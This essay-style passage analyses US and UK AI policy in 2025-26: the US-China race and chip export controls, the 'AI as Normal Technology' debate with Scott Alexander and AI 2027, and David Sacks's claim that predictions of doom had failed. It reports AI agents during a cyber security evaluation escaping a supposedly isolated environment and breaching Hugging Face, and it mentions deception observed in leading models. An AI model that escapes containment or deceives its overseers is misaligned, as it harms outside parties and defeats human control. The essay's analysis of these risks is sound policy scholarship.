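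**A Chinese lead would be worse.** This is plausible for surveillance, censorship and military power, and the CAISI results on jailbreaks give it some support for misuse. The evidence is much weaker for loss of control. An AI system that escaped its developers' control would be dangerous wherever it was developed. Which country led would matter only if one were more careful than the other, and racing gives both a reason to be less careful.

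Even if all four premises are partly true, the conclusion requires a comparison. Suppose a safety rule cuts the chance of a catastrophe from American AI by a, but has a chance c of costing America its lead, and a Chinese lead would raise the chance of catastrophe by w. The rule reduces the total danger if

a > c × w

As an example with invented numbers, if a Chinese lead would add five percentage points of risk and a rule had a 2% chance of causing that lead, the rule would add 0.1 percentage points of expected risk. The rule would be worth having on safety grounds if it cut domestic risk by more than that. Officials estimated none of these quantities, only the size of the current gap between American and Chinese AI. That gap helps a little in estimating the chance that a rule would cause a Chinese lead, but not in estimating how much risk the lead would add or how much domestic risk the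 rule would cut.

### Selling chips to China

Both sides of the argument about chip exports also cited the same small gap. In his June speech Sacks used it to argue for selling more American chips abroad. He praised the decision to scrap the Biden administration's "diffusion rule", which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. "Diffusion of our technology should be a good word," he said, according to Muhammad Zuhair of the technology site Wccftech. He argued that if America held back, Chinese suppliers would take the market, as Huawei had with telecoms equipment in the Gulf.

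Kessler unintentionally weakened this argument in his testimony that week. If Huawei could make only 200,000 chips and would sell nearly all of them in China, it had few to offer the Gulf in 2025. Kessler argued for vigilance because China could catch up quickly. The Action Plan took the same position a month later, recommending stronger enforcement of chip controls and an end to loopholes for chipmaking equipment. But that July the administration also decided to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. Lutnick said on CNBC that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to American technology.

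Critics in Washington drew the opposite conclusion from the close race. McGuire (2025) told a House committee in November that controls on chipmaking equipment were America's most decisive technological advantage over China. After Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 chips to China, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told another hearing that they would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported that the White House's top technology adviser defended the sales.

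A small gap cannot settle this dispute, because each side can explain it. Supporters of the controls can say they have held China back and should be tightened, while opponents can say China has nearly caught up in spite of them and America is only losing customers. Useful evidence would show how much extra computing power China gets from each sale, and how much faster Huawei improves if Chinese firms have to buy its chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent offered a little of this in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying that China had ordered few H200s because it was building up its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind".

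The United States was still loosening some chip export controls while tightening others. H200 shipments had begun by July 2026, according to Legis1. On 16 November the Commerce Department imposed new licensing rules to stop Chinese firms using advanced American chips through data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil. That same week Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

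### A small gap as a reason to test

The Action Plan argues for testing American models because their risks preview what adversaries will soon have. That argument becomes more urgent as the gap between American and Chinese models shrinks. If CAISI finds that a new American model gives real help with a biological attack, a seven-month lag gives the government about seven months before a Chinese model can do the same. Sacks's lowest figure gives it three. Anyone who believed his estimate had a strong reason to want the tests done early, preferably before release.

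A small gap between American and Chinese models also limits what American safeguards can achieve. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so users can remove any built-in refusals. A careful American developer might therefore keep a dangerous ability from criminals for only a few months. This is a reason to supplement safeguards with defences that work against any model, such as screening DNA orders, which Trump's advisers proposed.

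### Talks between the two governments

After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and China calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

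Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the meeting includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding would be broader if it holds. Trump also said during the Shenzhen trip that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

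The incident channel is the most practical of these steps, and it would need some regulation to work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents warrant a call. California's law already requires such reports, but the federal override that Trump proposed in December 2025 could remove that requirement.

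## The argument that AI is a normal technology

In August 2025, David Sacks argued that no AI developer was pulling away from the others. He was rejecting the idea of a fast take-off, in which AI improves itself so quickly that one developer may end up far ahead. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, had rejected the same idea in April in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, while people keep control of it by familiar means. Unlike a growth projection, their argument directly concerns how likely a catastrophe is and what would prevent one.

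### Inventing, building and adopting

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods, such as large language models, from the building of products that use them and the adoption of those products by people and firms. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden jump in what models can do need not cause a sudden change in the world. They also think AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it rather than when companies develop it.

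"AI as Normal Technology" argues that adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor had listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' futures, such as who will commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One example in the paper is a tool that the health records company Epic built to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its success in testing came from cases doctors had already spotted.

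Practice in the real world is slow too. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but developing them took more than two decades because companies could expand road trials only as fast as safety allowed.

Even where mistakes have minor consequences, adoption can be slow because organisations have to change the way they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when they rebuilt their factories around the production line and trained and hired workers differently.

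Narayanan and Kapoor distrust benchmarks as a guide to AI's effects. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests the ability to recall and apply memorised law, which language models do well. Automating the preparation of legal filings would change the profession far more, but that work is harder to test because it has no single right answer.

### Intelligence, power and control

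Many warnings about AI assume that a sufficiently intelligent system would escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor think the important property is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but better tools and knowledge give them far more power.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared loss of control as two steps, in which growing capability gives AI systems power and powerful systems then act against people. Researchers who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, tend to doubt that anyone can prevent the first step. They concentrate on alignment, the effort to make even a very powerful system act in human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they would rather stop capable systems from gaining dangerous power.

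"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more for control, because a system that could talk its operators into anything would get past many safeguards.

Most of the controls proposed in "AI as Normal Technology" come from ordinary engineering. An auditor can test a system before release, software can alert a person when the system's behaviour looks wrong, and a circuit breaker can halt operations that pass a danger threshold. The principle of least privilege, from cyber security, gives a system access only to what its task requires. The paper opposes requiring a human to approve every action, because the human would end up approving them without scrutiny, and it opposes relying on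 alignment alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative" of the risks they discuss, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. In the standard thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a robot sent to fetch paperclips quickly would fail much earlier, by stealing them, and its owner would shut it down and redesign it. They acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models but treat it as an engineering problem.

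### Resilience instead of restriction

"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation, the use of licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models to limit who can obtain powerful AI. It argues that enforcement would have to become steadily harsher because the knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling. It also argues that nonproliferation would leave the world dependent on a few companies, whose failures would spread to everyone using their models.

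"AI as Normal Technology" uses phishing emails to argue for defences outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether a marketer or a thief will send it. Email filters and secure browsers work whether a person or an AI wrote the email, and screening orders for dangerous biological materials works in the same way.

They call this approach resilience, and they divide it into measures that would help whatever AI becomes, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and measures that could backfire, such as releasing open models and spreading authority among many regulators. They admit that the second group could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they want policymakers to pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

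They also object to calculating the expected deaths from a disaster by multiplying its probability by the number of people it would kill. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophe, and forecasters' guesses vary by orders of magnitude. The objection is fair, but calling a risk speculative and giving it less attention is also a judgement about probability, only without a number. Their essay is more useful on how policy would affect the danger, because they explain how restrictions might fail and what might work instead.

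### Whether officials used it

Most of the texts that announced the 2025 policy change could not have drawn on the essay. Clifford's plan, Trump's January order, Vance's speech and Kyle's statement all came out before 14 April. The American plan followed in July, and none of its 30 footnotes cites the essay. In December, Trump cited no research for his objection to the cost of state laws. Someone may still have mentioned the essay in a hearing, a parliamentary report or a post, so this finding covers only the main policy documents.

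The advisers' circle knew of the argument, though. Narayanan and Kapoor thanked Dean Ball, who helped write the American plan, for comments on a draft. The essay was also widely read by the autumn. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 post, reported that the New York Times had published three opinion pieces about it in a month, one of them co-written by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Narayanan also presented the work at a World Bank conference, but that doesn't show that officials cited it.

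Several official arguments resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's. The closest is the American advisers' claim that slow adoption now holds AI back, since Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the benefits will not arrive automatically. Vance's claim that AI would never replace workers is a cruder version of their view of jobs, and he made it two months before they published. Sacks shared their doubts about a fast take-off but used them to argue against regulation, while Narayanan and Kapoor call the choice between regulation and adoption "a false tradeoff". A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, suggested that their title could become a "bumper-sticker-worthy catchphrase" and predicted that people would misinterpret it.

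### Their advice and what governments did

An official who adopted the whole argument would have had a long list of things to do.

| Their advice | The Trump administration | The British government |
|---|---|---|
| Require transparency from developers of high-stakes AI | Asked for a list of state disclosure laws that might breach the First Amendment | Promised to consult on a law covering the most powerful models |
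| Build defences outside the model | Proposed DNA screening for federally funded laboratories and plans for AI failures in critical services | Accepted a recommendation to expand UK AISI's research, which included societal resilience |
| Keep several regulators | Sought one federal standard that would override state laws | Kept existing regulators, while Clifford suggested a central body if they did too little for innovation |
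| Help people and firms adopt AI | Proposed tax-free training and research on AI's effects at work | Accepted a plan for skills, data and computing power |

Both governments' policies matched Narayanan and Kapoor's advice most closely on adoption. The Trump administration also encouraged open-weight models, as Narayanan and Kapoor would, and its DNA proposal is a good example of resilience. But it opposed the state disclosure rules that they considered useful whatever AI turns out to be. They also recommended taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts, and strengthening the safety net for people who lose work to automation. The American plan includes neither.

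The difference is sharpest on China. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote of "shrill U.S.-China arms race rhetoric" and saw little reason for countries to race into unsafe adoption, because the accidents would happen mostly at home. They compared AI with nuclear power, which never produced an arms race and whose accidents provoked a backlash in many countries. They cited the 700 state bills of 2024, dozens of which passed, as evidence that talk of a race had not slowed regulation. Cruz and Sacks cited the 2025 count as evidence that regulation was out of control.

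"AI as Normal Technology" excludes military AI on the ground that it involves secret capabilities and needs separate analysis. This leaves a large gap, because much of the American concern about China is military. Officials could accept everything in the essay and still believe in an arms race, but they would need other evidence for it.

### How fast people are adopting AI

A study by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Despite this widespread use, the tools assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and the estimated gain in labour productivity was only 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range are a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, which implies a 25% productivity gain for each hour of work with AI.

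The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. Fewer than 4% said they did in autumn 2023, and between 9% and 10% did in summer 2025. The Bureau then widened its question from the production of goods and services to any business function, which explains part of the rise to about 18% at the turn of 2026. Adoption has grown quickly, but most firms still reported no use more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, and a firm counts as a user even if it does very little with AI.

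*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander's reply to the essay, cites much higher adoption figures. He wrote it for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon surpasses people. In the surveys he cited, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. He argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at cautious institutions, while individuals were adopting general chatbots without asking their employers.

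Narayanan and Kapoor answered that such surveys mix trivial uses with risky ones. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but those uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its more capable "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after the models came out.

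The argument that AI is a normal technology is stronger than the opposing case on the pace of change in the whole economy. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) accepted its account of jobs despite disagreeing with it about risk. By May 2026 American growth was still about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some occupations that had looked vulnerable.

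But a national average is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Alexander's stronger point was that AI companies, governments and armed forces are the adopters who matter most. Whether a restaurant uses a chatbot doesn't affect whether a developer lets its models carry out AI research. Misuse is also possible without wide adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay of May 2026, writing that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They said their case on misuse rests on the balance between attackers and defenders. The Census figures therefore support their claims about jobs but leave open the question of biological and cyber attacks.

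### Faster models and the incidents of 2026

In March 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that the length of software task a leading model could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since then. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think this refutes their argument, because they predicted that AI's effects would be slow even if its capabilities rose quickly. For the same reason, they told readers disappointed by GPT-5 in August 2025 that a weak release was no reason to agree with them.

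This makes the argument consistent but hard to test with benchmarks. A better test is whether developers keep control of capable systems in practice. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber security evaluation. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, lists this incident with two others, one involving RubyGems in May and the other a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

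The Hugging Face attack does not fit well with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that risk comes mainly from deployment, because it happened during testing and harmed an outside company. They had expected that systems would have to prove themselves in less critical settings before anyone trusted them with more, but here the trial itself caused harm. Their advice looks better than their forecast, since they recommended controls such as isolation and limited access, and the agents got past a supposedly isolated environment. The attack did not come close to causing mass casualties or permanent loss of control, but it shows that a developer can fail at ordinary containment, which they had expected market pressure and regulation to encourage.

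A deeper challenge is the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which Alexander expects within two to ten years and thinks would make the essay's other claims moot. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system cannot remove outside bottlenecks, such as the need for trials on real people, by improving its own design. In September 2025, they added a footnote saying that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better one, would make this more likely.

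Narayanan and Kapoor have since looked for evidence on this point. *At a glance*, a list of their essays, describes one from August 2026 as early evidence from two case studies that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. In the paper behind it, Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and the limitation may not last, because engineering was once the hard part too.

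### Alexander's other objections

Alexander disputed the category of speculative risk. Nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as an ordinary risk, also lacks an agreed probability. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. He compared their approach to that of people who, in early 2020, thought a global coronavirus pandemic was too uncertain to prepare for. He argued that uncertainty about a danger does not justify acting as though its probability were zero.

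The comparison is a good argument against an official who does nothing, but a weaker one against Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to prepare in ways that would help against several dangers at once. They also recommended more research funding to reduce the uncertainty.

He doubted that their controls would hold against a very capable system. Good passwords and filters stop ordinary criminals, but a government that fears a foreign intelligence agency also checks whether its own staff are loyal. By analogy, he argued, people need to know that a highly capable AI system is aligned, because it will find ways around barriers designed for lesser threats. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that AI will be much more capable than people who are themselves using AI. Most of the disagreement about control is about this premise, which the adoption data cannot confirm or refute.

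### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025 the two sides set out 11 points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which three *AI 2027* authors co-wrote. *Common Ground* defines strong AGI as systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best humans at virtually everything. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would not be one if developers built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that in that case their view would have failed or ceased to be useful.

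Both sides thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They also thought it possible that AI would match the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still sometimes fail to book a flight. Narayanan and Kapoor later proposed, with Stephan Rabanser in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy.

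The agreements on policy matter more for the decisions of 2025. Both sides wrote that alignment is unsolved, that tests will often miss misalignment, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They opposed giving current systems autonomous control of critical infrastructure. They supported mandatory disclosure of frontier developers' safety measures, independent audits of models during and after training, and stronger legal protection for whistleblowers. They also agreed that a secret, rapid rise in capability inside a company would be dangerous, though they disagreed about how likely it was.

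An official could not properly cite the normal technology view as a reason to drop disclosure rules for frontier developers. Narayanan and Kapoor support such rules, as do the people they are best known for disagreeing with. Alexander had already described the two as "75% allies".

### The argument in 2026

In May 2026, Thompson objected that AI can develop dangers that even its developers don't expect, which might justify the government in keeping some products off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that an intervention is extraordinary if it restricts people before harm has occurred, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They argued that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

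They used the history of encryption as a warning. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, because it feared that criminals would use it. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Their example is selective, since a mistake about encryption could not have killed millions of people, but it shows that a government can misjudge a technology with good and bad uses.

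Their position on restrictions had become more detailed since 2025. They called chip export controls "a modest intervention", although they doubted the controls would stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. They thought voluntary testing before release was relatively mild and, if governments did it well, could give defenders time to prepare. Because open-weight models follow the most capable ones within months, they wanted governments to use those months to protect schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies.

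They wrote that governments had been slow to do that work, partly because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can act alone to restrict a company. They knew of no concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, the measures both camps had endorsed six months earlier.

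## The claim that predictions of doom had failed

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks posted about 600 words on X, opening with the claim that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". "Doomer" is a mocking word for someone who thinks AI may end in catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly, but they never claimed, as Sacks did, that events had already proved the pessimists wrong. None of the British or American strategy documents had argued that a catastrophe was unlikely, so Sacks's post is probably the closest a senior American official came to arguing it that year.

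### Sacks's post

Sacks wrote that the pessimists had predicted a "rapid take-off" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people. The leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave the others far behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". He thought the opposite was happening. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, an approving blog post, reprints his observations in full:

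- The leading models were getting similar scores on benchmarks.
- Companies kept overtaking one another with new versions, which he thought "shouldn't be possible" once one of them had taken off.
- Models were specialising in areas such as coding, mathematics or personality, and none was becoming all-knowing.

Sacks did not name anybody who had made the prediction or give a date for it. He wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and, near the end, that the market might still shrink to a few companies after the investment boom. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quotes the first caveat. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, reports the post at greater length but omits that caveat.

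Most of the post is about the benefits of competition. Sacks quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected similar models from many developers to produce a balance of power instead of one dominant AI. Such a balance would help prevent a single system or company from taking control, but it would help much less against misuse, because a criminal needs only one model without effective safeguards. Sacks also praised open-source models for offering 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, but these are the models whose safeguards users can most easily remove. He said the most likely bad outcome from AI was a dystopia in which the state and large companies combine to censor and control people, but again gave no date.

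Sacks's post came out while many people were complaining that GPT-5 was disappointing. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* answered him by pointing to METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, which was still rising fast. This is a good reply to the claim that progress had stalled, but Sacks himself had written of "strong improvement". He was comparing the companies with each other, and all five could improve very quickly while staying level.

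### Who had predicted a runaway leader

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known prediction of a fast take-off in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a fast take-off as one that lasts minutes, hours or days, and argued that the first project to begin one would almost certainly finish before any other had started. He didn't say when this would happen, and experts in the surveys he cited gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040.

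On Bostrom's account, a close race before take-off is no surprise. If take-off lasts a week, a company with a two-month lead will finish before its rivals start. Sacks was right that rivals could hardly overtake a company that had already taken off, but this shows only that no company had taken off by August 2025, and very few people had expected one to.

The most prominent forecast at the time was *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published four months before Sacks's post. In its scenario, the competitors of a fictional company, OpenBrain, are three to nine months behind it in late 2025. In early 2026 several competing models, one of them open-weight, match or beat OpenBrain's latest public model. OpenBrain's AI can do all the company's coding by March 2027 and surpasses people at every task by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore expected companies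 to keep matching each other's public models for a while, and they placed the take-off about 19 months after Sacks wrote, so he could not yet have known whether that prediction had failed.

The clustering did count against one detail of the scenario, because the lead was shorter than the three to nine months that Kokotajlo and his colleagues had imagined. They later put it at zero to two months. If take-off lasts most of a year, as it did in their scenario, a shorter lead makes a runaway leader less likely because rivals could begin before the leader had finished. But a lead matters more when research speeds up. In their scenario, the AI that automates coding makes algorithmic progress four times as fast, so a two-month lead would equal about eight months of ordinary progress.

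Other researchers worried about AI without expecting a runaway leader. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment, argued in 2018 that take-off would probably be gradual. A year later he described how people might lose control bit by bit to many AI systems as companies and governments came to depend on them. Sacks's observations are roughly what Christiano would have expected.

### Other predictions and their deadlines

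When human-level AI will arrive is a separate question from whether one company will pull far ahead in building it. *AI 2027* notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about 2030. In March 2025, Anthropic gave officials a more specific date, writing in its advice to the White House on the coming Action Plan that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written by a safety researcher, put the chance of that at around 6%, but still gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all.

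Elon Musk made a bolder prediction in April 2024, when he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. He was wrong on most readings, but even his deadline was more than four months away when Sacks wrote.

The title of *AI 2027* caused some confusion. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not, were later. Eli Lifland's median for an AI that could do all of a company's coding was 2030. He explained in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. In July 2025 the group added a note that pushed their forecast back by a year and a half but kept 2027 as a serious possibility.

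Critics later treated this lengthening as a failure. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus wrote that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was annoyed and felt misled. Marcus also noted that Vance had mentioned the scenario by name, so it was well known in the administration. Krishnan's complaint about the title was fair. But forecasters who move a date back are admitting that they were probably too early, and whether the event will happen at all is still an open question.

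In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20% within one to five years, according to HCAMag's *White House AI czar downplays AI's impact on employment*.

Sceptics often add two older warnings that Sacks didn't mention. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released the full model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had been too cautious about GPT-2, but it never predicted mass casualties. Automated spam did become common once better models were available. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The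 developers carried on and no disaster followed. The signatories had asked whether society should risk losing control of its civilisation, but they didn't predict that this would happen by any particular date. Sceptics can still reply that demanding an immediate halt implies the danger is fairly near.

| Who and when | Prediction or warning | Deadline | Position on 9 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
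| Bostrom, 2014 | One project far ahead after a fast take-off | None | Untested |
| OpenAI, 2019 | Misuse of GPT-2 to produce fake text | Soon after release | Little sign of it with GPT-2 |
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Possible loss of control | None | Untested |
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | More than four months left |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | About a year and a half left |
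| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Automated coding, then superintelligence | 2027 as the most likely year | About 19 months to the first step |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment of up to 20% | Between 2026 and 2030 | Period not yet begun |

### How far the evidence should move anyone

Bayes's rule gives a way to calculate how much an observation should change a belief. Let p be the probability that someone gives a prediction at the start. Let a be the chance of seeing the evidence if the prediction is right, and b the chance of seeing it if the prediction is wrong. The new probability is

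p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

The table applies the rule to invented numbers.

| Prediction | p | Evidence in August 2025 | a | b | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company will be far ahead by August 2025 | 20% | Leading models are level | 2% | 80% | 0.6% |
| One company will pull far ahead at some later date | 20% | Leading models are level | 50% | 80% | 14% |
| Catastrophe, probably by August 2025 | 10% | No catastrophe | 20% | 100% | 2% |
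| Catastrophe, almost certainly after August 2025 | 10% | No catastrophe | 99% | 100% | 9.9% |

The 50% in the second row allows for a future winner being more likely to have built a lead already, and for close races sometimes producing a clear leader late. With these numbers, Sacks's observations should cut belief in a later runaway leader by about a third, and pessimists who had relied on that idea should accept that reduction. The absence of a catastrophe almost eliminates the belief of someone who expected one by then, but it barely affects the belief of someone who expected one later.

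Belief in a runaway leader also feeds into belief in catastrophe. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if one company runs away and 7.5% if none does. With a 20% chance of a runaway leader, the overall risk is

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.10

If the chance of a runaway leader falls to 13.5% (rounded to 14% in the table), the overall risk falls from 10% to about 9.2%. To justify a larger drop, Sacks would need to show that catastrophe is very unlikely without a runaway leader. Srinivasan's point about a balance of power is an argument for this, but the benchmark scores don't support it.

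Later evidence could separate the two sides better. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a blog post, predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be improving itself in any meaningful way. Suppose the pessimists give a take-off by then a 30% chance and the blogger gives it 1%. A take-off would shift the odds thirtyfold towards the pessimists, but its absence would shift them towards the blogger by a factor of only 0.99 / 0.70, or about 1.4. A quiet 2027 would therefore not settle the argument, although several quiet years in a row would be stronger evidence.

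### Jobs, donors and pessimism

Sacks had begun attacking the "doomer cult" before his August post. At the Amazon conference in June he said he did not expect a "giant wave of unemployment", because AI replaces pieces of a job more easily than a whole one, according to Quartz's *Trump AI czar doesn't think the tech will lead to a 'giant wave of unemployment'*. In August he called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself", arguing that models needed people to give them context, prompt them and check their output. This reasonably described the models of 2025, but Amodei's forecast covered the following five years.

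The early data were mixed. Lichtenberg contrasted the post with a survey by the employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which recorded a 140% jump in layoffs in July 2025 and linked nearly half of them to AI and "technological updates". The survey relied on the reasons employers gave, and they may have blamed new technology because it sounds better than weak sales. The low American unemployment of May 2026 fits Sacks's view better than Amodei's, but the period covered by Amodei's prediction had only just begun.

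Sacks also made an undated forecast, telling the June audience that AI could raise American growth to "something like 4 or 5%". A year later growth was about average. Calling his forecast a failure on that evidence would be as unfair as his dismissal of the pessimists in August 2025.

By November Sacks had moved from criticizing the forecasts to criticizing the people who funded them. He wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had turned Americans against AI. As evidence of its influence, he cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He also relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the groups that warn about AI. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports her finding that a few donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had put more than $1 billion into studying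 or reducing existential risk from AI.

The money appears to be real, though "study or reduce" covers technical research as well as campaigning. The money's effect on public opinion is much harder to see. In the same poll, which Stanford published, Canadians and the Dutch were about as doubtful as Americans. Many of the donors belong to the effective altruism movement. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement, told Roytburg that the public mostly worried about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns. Even if donors had shaped opinion, that would not be evidence about how dangerous AI is.

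At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Sacks called pessimism a "self-inflicted injury" and feared that a "fit of pessimism" could make America lose the AI race with China (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). He again cited the Stanford poll. His example of overreaction was Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres, which has more to do with energy, jobs and local opposition than with people losing control of AI.

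Other officials became less sure during 2026. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that a new frontier model had led them to reconsider the view, common among them a year earlier, that fears about AI's capabilities were greatly overstated. Its author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Sacks had left his post by June. In August he was still arguing against Anthropic, now over its proposals for regulation, according to the headlines on Fortune's *David Sacks* page.

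### How earlier forecasts turned out

Predictions about the pace of AI have a mixed record, and the largest errors were underestimates. Sacks would have had a better argument if pessimists had regularly exaggerated that pace.

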